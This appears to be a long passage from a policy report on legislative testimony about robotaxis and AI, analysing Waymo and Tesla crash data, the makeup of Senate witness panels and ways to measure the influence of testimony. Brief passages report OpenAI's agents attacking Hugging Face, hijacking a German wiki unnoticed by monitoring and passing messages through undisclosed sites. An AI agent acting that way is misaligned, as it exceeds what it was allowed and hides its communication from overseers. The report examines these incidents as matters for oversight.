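The injury result is based on about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to about 74 percent, so the adjustment affects the size of the result but not its direction. The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected. Chance is an implausible explanation for a gap that wide, even with such a small count.

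Waymo's injury rate was 90 percent below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. That difference reflects the benchmarks more than how the company's cars performed. Across cities, Waymo's rate varied only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varied from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

### The insurance institute's assessment

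The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, tested Waymo's record with a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents once they had removed duplicates. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not real crashes, such as a parking gate striking the car. They also dropped two reports with too little detail, which left 736 incidents.

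Three reviewers read each crash account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. At least two of the three had to agree. They judged that 159 of the crashes met or might have met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

In the study, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68 percent fewer crashes (a ratio of 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo had 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone, almost the same as the company's own figure. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported that Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its earlier analyses.

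The two sets of results differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer crashes there, though their injury crash rates, 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, give a reduction of about 76 percent. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers' injury crashes in the city is five times theirs. The allowance for unreported crashes explains about 40 percent of the absolute difference. Location probably explains some of the rest, because the institute's benchmark includes Oakland and other areas around the bay, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on either benchmark, but a precise percentage for San Francisco is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

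Some of the institute's findings are too uncertain to use as evidence for either side. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes involving a cyclist was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62 percent lower to more than three and a half times as high. In Waymo's later data, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

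The researchers found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for the period. Human drivers in the same areas drove 222 billion miles, and 4,895 of their vehicles were in fatal crashes. At that rate, a human-driven fleet would have had about one in the distance Waymo covered, so finding none shows almost nothing about whether Waymo's rate is lower. The human rate here is also about twice the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts both vehicles in a two-car fatal crash. To show that it matches this higher rate or does better, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, instead of 275 million. Witnesses who say how many miles are needed to compare deaths should therefore specify which human rate they are using.

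IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, to keep one clear record for each crash, and to use the same injury scale as the police.

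### Objections to the evidence

Waymo's employees chose the outcomes and built the benchmarks in the company's studies. The institute's work addresses much of the resulting concern about independence, but it is not completely separate from Waymo. Two of its three authors had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers, and all three relied on Waymo's mileage. Waymo would need to have overstated that mileage more than fivefold, by mistake or deliberately, for its true injury rate to equal the human one.

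Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used an AI model to classify these accounts, then checked the results against the separate record of which parts of the vehicles touched. According to that record, the automated vehicle struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the written accounts when they found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Jang's analysis of the contact record supports the general pattern. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the car in front about 12 percent as often as another car hit them from behind.

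Injury comparisons favor Waymo partly because many of its cars are empty. A human-driven car always has someone inside, while about half of Waymo's cars in the institute's sample had no one. In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car was carrying someone, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the 38-point gap.

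Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. As a rough estimate, if all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars in Jang's sample, its injury rate would be about 56 percent higher, and the reduction would fall from 82 to about 72 percent. Putting fewer people at risk is still a benefit, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic.

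Driving conditions also limit the claim. None of the five cities in Waymo's analysis has much snow, so the results cannot show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo can't adjust it for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads may explain some of the difference in severity, though Waymo's weighting by location should reduce this problem.

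**Software changes** could make Waymo's cars less safe with little effect on its main figures, which combine every version of its system. If a faulty update had doubled the injury rate over the latest 50 million miles, the combined reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 percent. Waymo argues that using shorter periods makes each result less certain, and that its internal safety checks assess each new version. But its fleet now drives far enough in three months for outsiders to calculate a useful quarterly injury rate, which would reveal a large deterioration sooner.

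The results also depend on which human drivers self-driving cars are compared with. Streetsblog USA considers the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe". A stricter benchmark would include only sober, attentive drivers, but researchers cannot directly calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Crash statistics can show how Waymo compares with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment. In the Swiss Re insurance study, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions against all human-driven cars were only two percentage points larger, so the age of those cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, still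 wants more evidence before insurers price automated miles differently. It says insurers need credible data on how often losses happen, what causes them and how much repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

Professional drivers are another useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed at a similar rate to the ride-hail drivers. But the data included only about a million driverless miles from Waymo, so the study provides little evidence about the company's current fleet.

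These crash rates exclude harms that involve no collision. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Such delays rarely appear in the data that companies send to the federal government. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which another vehicle swerved around its car and hit something else, unless its own car made contact. It does so to match police data, which also omit vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison fair, but a car could repeatedly disrupt traffic and still have a good crash rate. To assess these harms, legislators would need separate counts of how often the cars block emergency vehicles and illegally pass school buses, and of how often they encounter each.

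### Tesla's supervised miles

Moravy's figures for Tesla look much like Waymo's. He gave one major collision every 5.1 million miles for Tesla, or about 0.20 per million miles, and a US average of one every 699,000 miles, or about 1.43 per million. Tesla's rate would be 86 percent lower.

The similarity is misleading because people supervise these Teslas, and the crash rate doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes they correct. Suppose they correct 99 of every 100 mistakes that would otherwise cause a major collision. A car that has one such collision every 5.1 million miles with supervision would then have one every 51,000 miles without it, far more often than the average driver. If people correct only half of the mistakes, the car would have one about every 2.5 million miles without supervision.

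Supervision can also make driving more dangerous. IIHS shares Cummings's concern about the monotony of the task, and adds that many people trust the technology too much. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mainly on freeways or in good weather, those miles would have fewer crashes even if the software did not improve safety. A driverless taxi has to complete the trip its passenger orders within its service area, without a driver in the car who can take over.

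Tesla's choice of benchmark adds to the problem. Chief executive Elon Musk and other company leaders have cited statistics that they say prove the system is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes two main criticisms by researchers. Tesla counted its own crashes that set off an airbag but compared them with a national rate that included much less severe crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many recent safety features.

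Comparing rates for different types of crashes can exaggerate a safety benefit, as Waymo's data show. Its cars had 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human rate for airbag crashes. Compared with the human rate for crashes causing any injury, the reduction would be 92 percent, even though the cars would be no safer.

On June 15, 2026, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal called Tesla's analysis "weak and misleading" in a letter to NHTSA. They asked whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the crash data behind them, asked for an answer by July 7, and urged it to strengthen reporting requirements. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters. The criticisms don't show that the system is more dangerous than ordinary driving. To find out whether it is, researchers would need to compare similar Teslas on similar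 roads with the system on and off. They would also need to use the same definition of a crash for both groups and include crashes that happen shortly after a driver takes over.

### How the testimony compares with the data

Waymo's record supports several of the industry's statements to Congress, but witnesses and senators often used it to make claims about deaths or other companies. Jang's study covers every operator that files federal reports, but it compares the types of crashes vehicles have, not how often they crash. A company's cars could therefore have a reassuring mix of crash types and still crash far too often.

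| Claim made to legislators | What the data show through June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers (Peña, 2026) | Supported on surface streets in its main cities, by both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues |
| Waymo's cars have about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death (Peña, 2026) | Supported; the latest figure is about a twentieth, but it depends on only three crashes |
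| Waymo has 89 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco (Farrah, 2026) | A large reduction is well supported; the exact percentage depends on the human benchmark |
| Congressional inaction is "unsafe" because automated cars would prevent deaths (Cruz, 2026) | Plausible for Waymo, given its record on serious injuries, but nobody has yet shown a lower death rate directly |
| Automated vehicles in general make roads safer (industry witnesses, 2026) | Not shown; only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate |
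| Supervised Teslas travel about seven times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle (Moravy, 2026) | Not evidence that the software is safer than a human driver |
| Self-driving cars are "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment" (Cummings, 2016) | Out of date as a description of Waymo's crash record in its current cities; its data do not cover snow |

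## Who is invited to testify

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rate, so legislators who want to know how safe driverless cars are have good reason to invite it. Senator Markey also needed Waymo to tell him where its remote staff work. The same argument applies to AI companies, since METR could not have investigated the attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI's cooperation. Critics of industry-heavy panels accept that companies know more about their own systems, but object that when most witnesses come from one industry, legislators start to treat the remedies that suit it as the only practical ones.

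Companies also miss things that outsiders find. The Next Web reported that two outside researchers searching the internet had found a hijacking of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents that no monitoring system had caught. Six research groups then said the agents had used at least 10 other undisclosed sites to pass messages. A committee that heard only from OpenAI would have depended on the company both to notice such behaviour and to disclose it.

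### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

Leach (2026) argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that industry witnesses shape what senators think is possible. The study covers six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including Altman's first appearance and the session with former employees. Leach sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes, drawing on Steven Lukes's work on the power to shape what people believe is in their interest and Langdon Winner's argument that early choices about a technology become hard to undo.

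Leach found that senators took up three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. Such claims also came from outside industry. Russell, a Berkeley professor, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

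Some speakers presented AI as inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Speakers also raised national rivalry. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets.

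Leach argues that these ideas make strict regulation look futile or un-American. She also sees a contradiction in how industry witnesses described AI, as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The two claims are compatible if AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, and American rules affect only which country leads. That defence depends on the idea of national rivalry, which may be why that idea comes up so often.

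The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of witnesses. It reports that 21 people testified, but also that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The list in its Appendix A supports the total of 21 but not the second figure. Leaving out whole hearings cannot explain the difference of five witnesses, because every panel had three or four.

| How Appendix A labels the witnesses | Number | Share of 21 |
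|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | 38% |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 | 14% |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | 10% |
| Academia, with no technology industry label | 4 | 19% |
| News and broadcasting | 3 | 14% |
| Government | 1 | 5% |

Leach's list of witnesses does not fully support the claim in her abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The industry has a majority, 11 of 21, only if it includes all three people labelled as both industry and something else: Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher. It is odd to count Bengio as a representative of AI companies, since he had signed a public letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Of the eight witnesses labelled only as industry, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic led companies that mainly build frontier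 models. The others came from Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and three smaller companies whose representatives testified about election deepfakes.

### Did the witnesses change what senators thought possible?

Leach chose the themes alone and reported no check by a second coder. She set out to find ideas that served the industry and did not count how often witnesses or senators rejected them. The quotations therefore show that the ideas were present, but not how dominant they were. Ideas that serve an industry can also be correct.

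The senators' views are also hard to attribute to the witnesses they heard. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Dally used the same metaphor. He therefore did not get the idea from Dally's testimony, though he may have picked it up from the industry elsewhere. At the second hearing, the chairman, Blumenthal, dismissed the idea of a pause, unpersuaded that it was possible, even though two of the three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter asking for one.

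Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman suggested licensing at the first hearing, and by the second Blumenthal had decided that Congress needed a regulatory agency. Licensing would limit the companies' power, even if it would not stop development.

The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 30, 2026 is a rough test of whether the choice of witnesses affects which remedies are discussed, because no frontier AI company was on the panel. Altman declined Hawley's invitation. The witnesses proposed outside inspection, strict liability and limits on automated AI research, which is consistent with such an effect. But Hawley, who chose the witnesses, had announced his own liability bill the day before, so he did not get the idea from their testimony.

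Republican members of the subcommittee also repeatedly raised competition with China, although no AI developer was there to do so. This suggests that senators do not need company witnesses to repeat the industry's arguments. Companies may still have influenced them, because executives can reach senators outside hearings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. House Speaker Mike Johnson had also joined President Trump's closed meeting with AI executives the day before the hearing.

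A witness list depends on who agrees to come as well as whom the committee wants. Like Altman, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, turned down a public session in 2026. He declined Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to a June hearing, where he would have faced questions about Nvidia's business in China, according to Legis1. In September, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that both men would miss an inquiry that followed a hack of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic had asked for another date.

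### A count of nine panels

The table counts each witness once, by their main employer at the time of the hearing. Any company or trade association goes in the first group, whatever it sells. The university group includes emeritus professors, and the last group covers charities, think tanks and research organisations.

| Date | Committee | Subject | Companies and trade bodies | Universities | Charities, think tanks and research groups |
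|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2016 | Senate Commerce | Cars | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| February 14, 2017 | House subcommittee | Cars | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| February 4, 2026 | Senate Commerce | Cars | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| October 26, 2022 | House of Commons Transport Committee | Cars | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | AI | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | AI | 1 | 2 | 0 |
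| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | AI | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| June 11, 2026 | Senate Banking | AI | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | AI agents | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Companies and trade bodies supplied 11 of the 14 witnesses at the three American hearings on cars, and 9 of the 19 at the five on AI. Each car panel had one witness from outside the industry, who had to answer three or four industry witnesses. The AI panels varied much more. Republicans chaired both the 2025 hearing, where every witness came from a company, and the "Rogue AI" hearing, where the only company represented was Dragos, which does not develop frontier AI. The choice of witnesses for the AI hearings therefore seems to depend more on the chair's purpose than on the chair's party.

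None of these panels included a government official. NHTSA, which could have given senators its assessment of the companies' crash reports, was absent from all three car panels in Congress. The House aviation subcommittee did hear from the FAA's Michael Whitaker about drones in 2015.

Nine panels are too few to describe Congress. All nine come from prominent hearings, none of them about drones, and a random sample might look different. The British row covers only one of four sessions, and the Transport Committee heard from a safety charity, an academic critic and a sceptical author later in the inquiry. Affiliation is also a crude guide to opinion. Marcus counts as a university witness but had worked in the industry, and Kalra counts as a researcher although her husband had co-founded a company working on automated vehicles.

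The number of witnesses also doesn't measure how much attention each one gets. A senator can spend all five minutes of questioning on a single witness, and journalists may quote only the most famous person on the panel.

### Research on larger numbers of witnesses

Political scientists have assembled much larger samples. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, compiled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, an average of about ten witnesses per hearing. They found that the mix of witnesses varied over time and between committees. Many factors affect whom committees listen to, and partisan incentives matter most, according to a summary of the study by Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*

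Partisan selection is a different problem from dominance by companies. A committee could invite few companies and still hear only from people who agree with its majority. Ban, Park and You's later book on hearings, *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), emphasises that members are not experts in most of the fields they legislate on and depend on outsiders for information. The choice of outsiders matters because of that dependence. But the data end in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether hearings on frontier AI are more one-sided than other hearings.

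In *Parliamentary select committees*, Berry and Kippin recorded every witness at UK Parliament committee sessions between October 8 and November 7, 2013. They counted 583 witnesses at 167 sessions, about 3.5 per session. They analysed the witnesses' gender, type of organisation and, for academics, the location of their universities. Berry noted the gender imbalance in these results in *New analysis reveals what types of organisation give evidence*. Because the data cover only one month, a single large inquiry could have noticeably affected the totals.

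Rules also affect who is heard. Pedersen, Halpin and Rasmussen, in *Who Gives Evidence to Parliamentary Committees?*, compared parliamentary committees and found that the procedure for calling witnesses and the committees' agendas both influenced which kinds of groups took part and how concentrated the evidence was. This matters when comparing Congress with the UK Parliament, where anyone can send written evidence to an inquiry but the committee chooses whom to question in person.

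British committees have tried to hear from a wider range of witnesses. Beswick and Elstub (2019), in *Between diversity representation and best evidence*, studied how MPs and parliamentary staff regard these efforts. They noted that researchers knew very little about whether political leaders value such engagement. Marc Geddes, who began a year-long fellowship with Parliament in August 2021, later found that committees were giving more weight to witnesses' lived experience and to how well they represent society. The University of Edinburgh reported that the growing volume of evidence was also straining committees' staff and resources.

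All 36 people in the table of nine panels appeared as experts or as representatives of organisations. Hearings on cars and AI could also benefit from testimony by people with first-hand experience of the technology. A firefighter who has had to move a stalled robotaxi, or a blind passenger who depends on robotaxis, knows things that crash rates and safety cases leave out. One person's experience cannot show how common a problem is, but legislators can use it to decide which problems to count.

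### Industry money and disclosure rules

A professor who testifies may look independent of the industry but still rely on it. A company can fund research, hire an academic as a consultant or provide data that are unavailable elsewhere. In AI, it can also supply the computing power that large experiments need and few universities can afford. Leach quotes Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who argue that, with very few exceptions, even AI research labs depend on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

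Researchers who depend on companies in this way may choose questions that don't upset the company, or avoid criticism that could lose them access, without saying anything false. Leach gives an example from inside the industry, where Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethical AI team, after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. But money is a poor predictor of what a particular witness will say. Leach lists both Marcus and Bengio as connected with the industry, yet they were among the strongest supporters of regulation on their panels.

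The House disclosure rule covers government money and posts in interested organisations, so it would reveal little of this. A professor whose laboratory is funded by a technology company could fill in the form truthfully without mentioning the company. Kalra volunteered her husband's connection with Nuro, which the rule would not have required her to disclose because it covers only the witness's own posts.

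The Senate, where most of the hearings in the table took place, has no equivalent rule for all its committees. The five witnesses at the "Rogue AI" hearing took an oath, but an oath does not require witnesses to volunteer who pays for their work.

Better disclosure would have to cover more than companies. Hobbhahn's organisation does the kind of evaluation he asked Congress to require, and a campaign group may depend on donors who already favour a particular law. Committees could ask every witness to list all significant public or private funding related to the subject from the past three years. That would help senators decide what to ask, though they would still have to judge the evidence.

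### Briefings and forums behind closed doors

Some of the largest audiences for AI testimony in Congress have been at closed sessions. About 70 senators attended a classified briefing on July 11, 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. Senior officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House spoke. The secrecy is clearly justifiable, since officials cannot discuss intelligence about foreign AI programmes in public.

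It is harder to justify for the AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began that September. More than 60 senators attended the first, on September 13, alongside Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) records that Schumer afterwards described several areas of agreement, including a role for government in regulating AI. The public had to rely on such accounts to learn what the executives had accepted. Before the forum, Fortune (2023) reported criticism of its closed format and its guest list, which included many executives with a financial interest in the technology but only a few ethics researchers.

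A closed session can make it easier for executives to admit problems and for senators to ask basic questions, but then neither has to defend what they said. Organisers could keep some of the benefit of privacy while having participants publish written statements, as they did for the December 2023 forum on "doomsday scenarios".

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra to his private briefing on September 16, 2026, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. He wrote to colleagues that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The Next Web said the speakers had no direct stake in how the rules are written. They had no AI products to sell, but Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for greater caution, and Sanders had already introduced a bill to pause AI development.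 Sanders chose speakers who shared his concerns, much as other senators had filled panels with executives.

After the briefing, Tegmark said concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines for sale in the United States. Altman had suggested something similar in public three years earlier, when he asked senators for a licensing system.

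## How the influence of testimony can be measured

Tegmark and Altman both suggested an "FDA for AI", but if Congress ever creates one, their testimony may not be the reason. Other witnesses made similar proposals, companies discussed AI rules with senators in private, and some senators may have wanted an agency before anyone testified. To tell whether a hearing made the difference, researchers need a theory of what hearings do and consistent tests for comparing testimony with the law that follows.

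### Three views of what hearings do

One view is that legislators hold hearings to learn. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that committees gather specialised knowledge for the rest of the chamber. *Information and Congressional Hearings*, by Diermeier and Feddersen, responds to the objection that committee members seldom seem persuaded by what they hear. In its mathematical model, a hearing can inform the rest of the chamber even if it teaches the committee nothing. The model assumes that hearings require resources and reveal at least some real information.

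A simplified example shows why the effort of holding a hearing matters. Suppose passing a bill is worth 10 units of effort to a committee, and a hearing takes 4. Only the committee knows whether the bill has a serious flaw, and the other legislators will pass it only after a hearing that exposes none. A sound bill always survives the hearing, so the committee gains 10 − 4 = 6 by holding one. A flawed bill survives one time in five, so the committee can expect 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2 and won't hold one. The other legislators therefore learn something from the committee's willingness to hold a hearing, as well as from the testimony.

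A chair can undo this by picking friendly witnesses. If they raise a flawed bill's chance of survival to 0.6, the committee's expected payoff from a hearing is 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. Because the payoff is positive, the committee will hold the hearing whether or not the bill is sound.

A second view is that hearings build public support for decisions that legislators have already made. Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a study of financial legislation, noted that committee staff draft many important bills under the supervision of the chair, who also chooses the witnesses. Chairs can use experts to reinforce ideas already in a draft or to introduce new ones that suit their agenda. The best argument for this view is that a sponsor who has already decided still needs votes from colleagues, who may trust an expert more than a politician.

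Lerner borrowed a theory of persuasion to explain when that trust is reasonable. Listeners must believe that a speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interests. If they doubt that the speaker shares their interests, they may still believe someone who would suffer for lying or whom a rival witness could contradict. A one-sided panel has no such rival. Testimony that wins votes in this way can decide whether a bill passes without changing its text.

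A third view is that hearings are performances. David Mayhew, another political scientist, argued that members of Congress take public positions to win elections. A senator can benefit from confronting an unpopular executive on camera even if no bill follows. Political scientists call this grandstanding. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* extends the idea to the choice of witnesses. It models inviting an advocate as posturing that brings political gains.

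However, legislators can grandstand and still learn from a hearing. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande asked congressional staff to judge exchanges between legislators and witnesses. Members of the president's party were less confrontational than members of the opposing party, but drew out about as much information. This finding concerns the information that hearings reveal, which legislators may still ignore.

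The balance between these purposes also seems to vary by subject. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) studied nearly 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that committees' supply of "good" information fell rapidly on some issues and much less on others. Their data end before Congress held its main hearings on self-driving cars and frontier AI.

### Why influence is hard to prove

A bill may resemble a witness's proposal because the sponsor already held that view and invited a witness who shared it. Hawley, for example, announced his AI liability bill before his hearing.

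Organisations that testify usually lobby in private too, often for the same proposals. Some lobby without testifying, as OpenAI did around the "Rogue AI" hearing. If OpenAI's preferred wording later appears in a bill, the company may still have influenced the bill, but not by testifying at that hearing.

An accident can also lead to both a hearing and a bill. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, senators had reason to question witnesses and to write new rules, and they might have written the same rules without the testimony. A draft bill can influence testimony too, when a witness reads it and recommends what it already contains.

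### Four tests

These tests cannot remove all of those problems, but they can separate strong cases from weak ones:

1. Timing: did the proposal appear in testimony before it appeared in a draft?
2. Specificity: is the wording or mechanism distinctive enough to trace?
3. Credit: does a sponsor, committee report or government reply attribute the change to the witness?
4. Rival explanations: could lobbying, an agency's work or an incident explain the change equally well?

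Timing is the only test that can rule out a hearing as the source of a proposal, because a proposal made before the hearing can't have come from it. A proposal's appearance after a hearing is weak evidence that the hearing produced it, since most provisions in a final law follow some hearing. Researchers need the date when legislators settled on the text, which may be months before they published it.

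A proposal that appears in both testimony and a bill is stronger evidence of influence when it is specific, because legislators often arrive at broad ideas independently. Suppose researchers start by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a witness influenced a bill, and that any bill the witness influenced would certainly contain the proposal. Finding the proposal in the bill raises that chance to only 18 percent if half of all other bills would contain it anyway, but to 92 percent if one in a hundred would. A call for "stronger oversight" resembles the first case. A requirement for a safety case is more distinctive, though companies in other industries already write safety cases.

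Credit is strongest as evidence of influence when a committee connects a named witness to a particular clause. For example, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report *Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017* (2017) describes testimony from Kelly Horn, who represented a group of Midwestern states. Horn said the Energy Department read the rules on its transport safety grants too narrowly, which would make the money less effective. The report explains that the bill clarified how states could use the grants. This is much better evidence than a sponsor's general thanks to the witnesses, though a committee may still prefer to credit an expert over a lobbyist who made the same point.

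This invented example applies all four tests to a robotaxi bill. The head of a firefighters' association testifies on March 3 that every robotaxi should have an outside handle that lets emergency crews disable the motor within 30 seconds.

| Test | What researchers find | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The January draft has nothing on emergency access; the April draft requires the handle | The hearing could be the source |
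| Specificity | The draft and the testimony both specify an outside handle and 30 seconds, but so does a fire service manual from the year before | Coincidence is unlikely, but the drafters could have copied the manual |
| Credit | The committee's report cites the witness | The testimony probably mattered, at least as a justification |
| Rival explanations | The association met the sponsor's staff on February 12, and a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on February 20 | The handle might have entered the bill without a hearing |

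The association probably influenced this bill, but it may not have needed the hearing to do so. A staff draft from late February that already required the handle would show that the idea did not come from the March testimony. If the other chamber had a similar bill and the association lobbied both committees equally, but only the committee that heard the firefighter added the handle, the hearing would look more important. Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, recommend this kind of comparison because House and Senate committees often hear different witnesses on similar bills.

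The tests will miss some influence. A sponsor may drop a clause after a critic explains what is wrong with it, and few committees would credit the critic. A hearing can also change an agency's behaviour without producing a bill. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models hearings as a signal of how willing a committee is to write a law overruling an agency. If the agency gives way, researchers have no new law to compare with the testimony.

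### How often British governments accept recommendations

Researchers can use the British government's replies to select committee reports to count the recommendations it accepts. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied seven select committees between 1997 and 2010 and interviewed over 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation, select committees produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in that period, with almost 40,000 recommendations and conclusions, about 19,000 of them aimed at central government. Governments accepted around 40 percent of the recommendations and implemented a similar proportion.

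This is good evidence that governments don't routinely ignore committees, but the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much committees change. About 40 percent of recommendations asked for a small policy change or for an existing policy to continue, and agreeing to continue a policy changes nothing. Committees can also raise their acceptance rate by asking for less. Only about 20 percent of recommendations concerned the government's flagship policies, so the overall rate could be high even if committees had little success on the issues ministers cared about most.

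A committee's recommendations also may not come from testimony. Its members may have held a view before the inquiry, or taken it from written evidence or their own staff. To credit a witness with a change in policy, researchers would have to trace the proposal from the testimony to the committee's report, and then from the report to the change.

The interviews revealed influence that counting recommendations would not have shown. Benton said in the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'* that committees' most important effect was deterrence, because officials consider how their decisions would look to a committee. She also thought committees could tip a debate already under way, as the Health Committee did over the smoking ban in 2005. Interviews can explain why officials acted, but interviewees may misremember or exaggerate a committee's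 importance.

More publicity does not necessarily mean more influence. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* found that committees had clearly raised their public profile in the 2010–15 Parliament, but that it was less clear whether they had more effect on government.

### Advocacy and the problem of choosing cases

American research on attempts to influence Congress is less encouraging. *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), a chapter in a book by the sociologist Paul Burstein, describes an earlier test in which advocacy reported in print had "virtually no impact" on policy change. Burstein thought testimony might work better because legislators ask for it and can question the witness. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing the information in testimony with what later became law. However, a popular proposal may both attract better-prepared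 witnesses and be more likely to pass, so a correlation would not show that the testimony helped.

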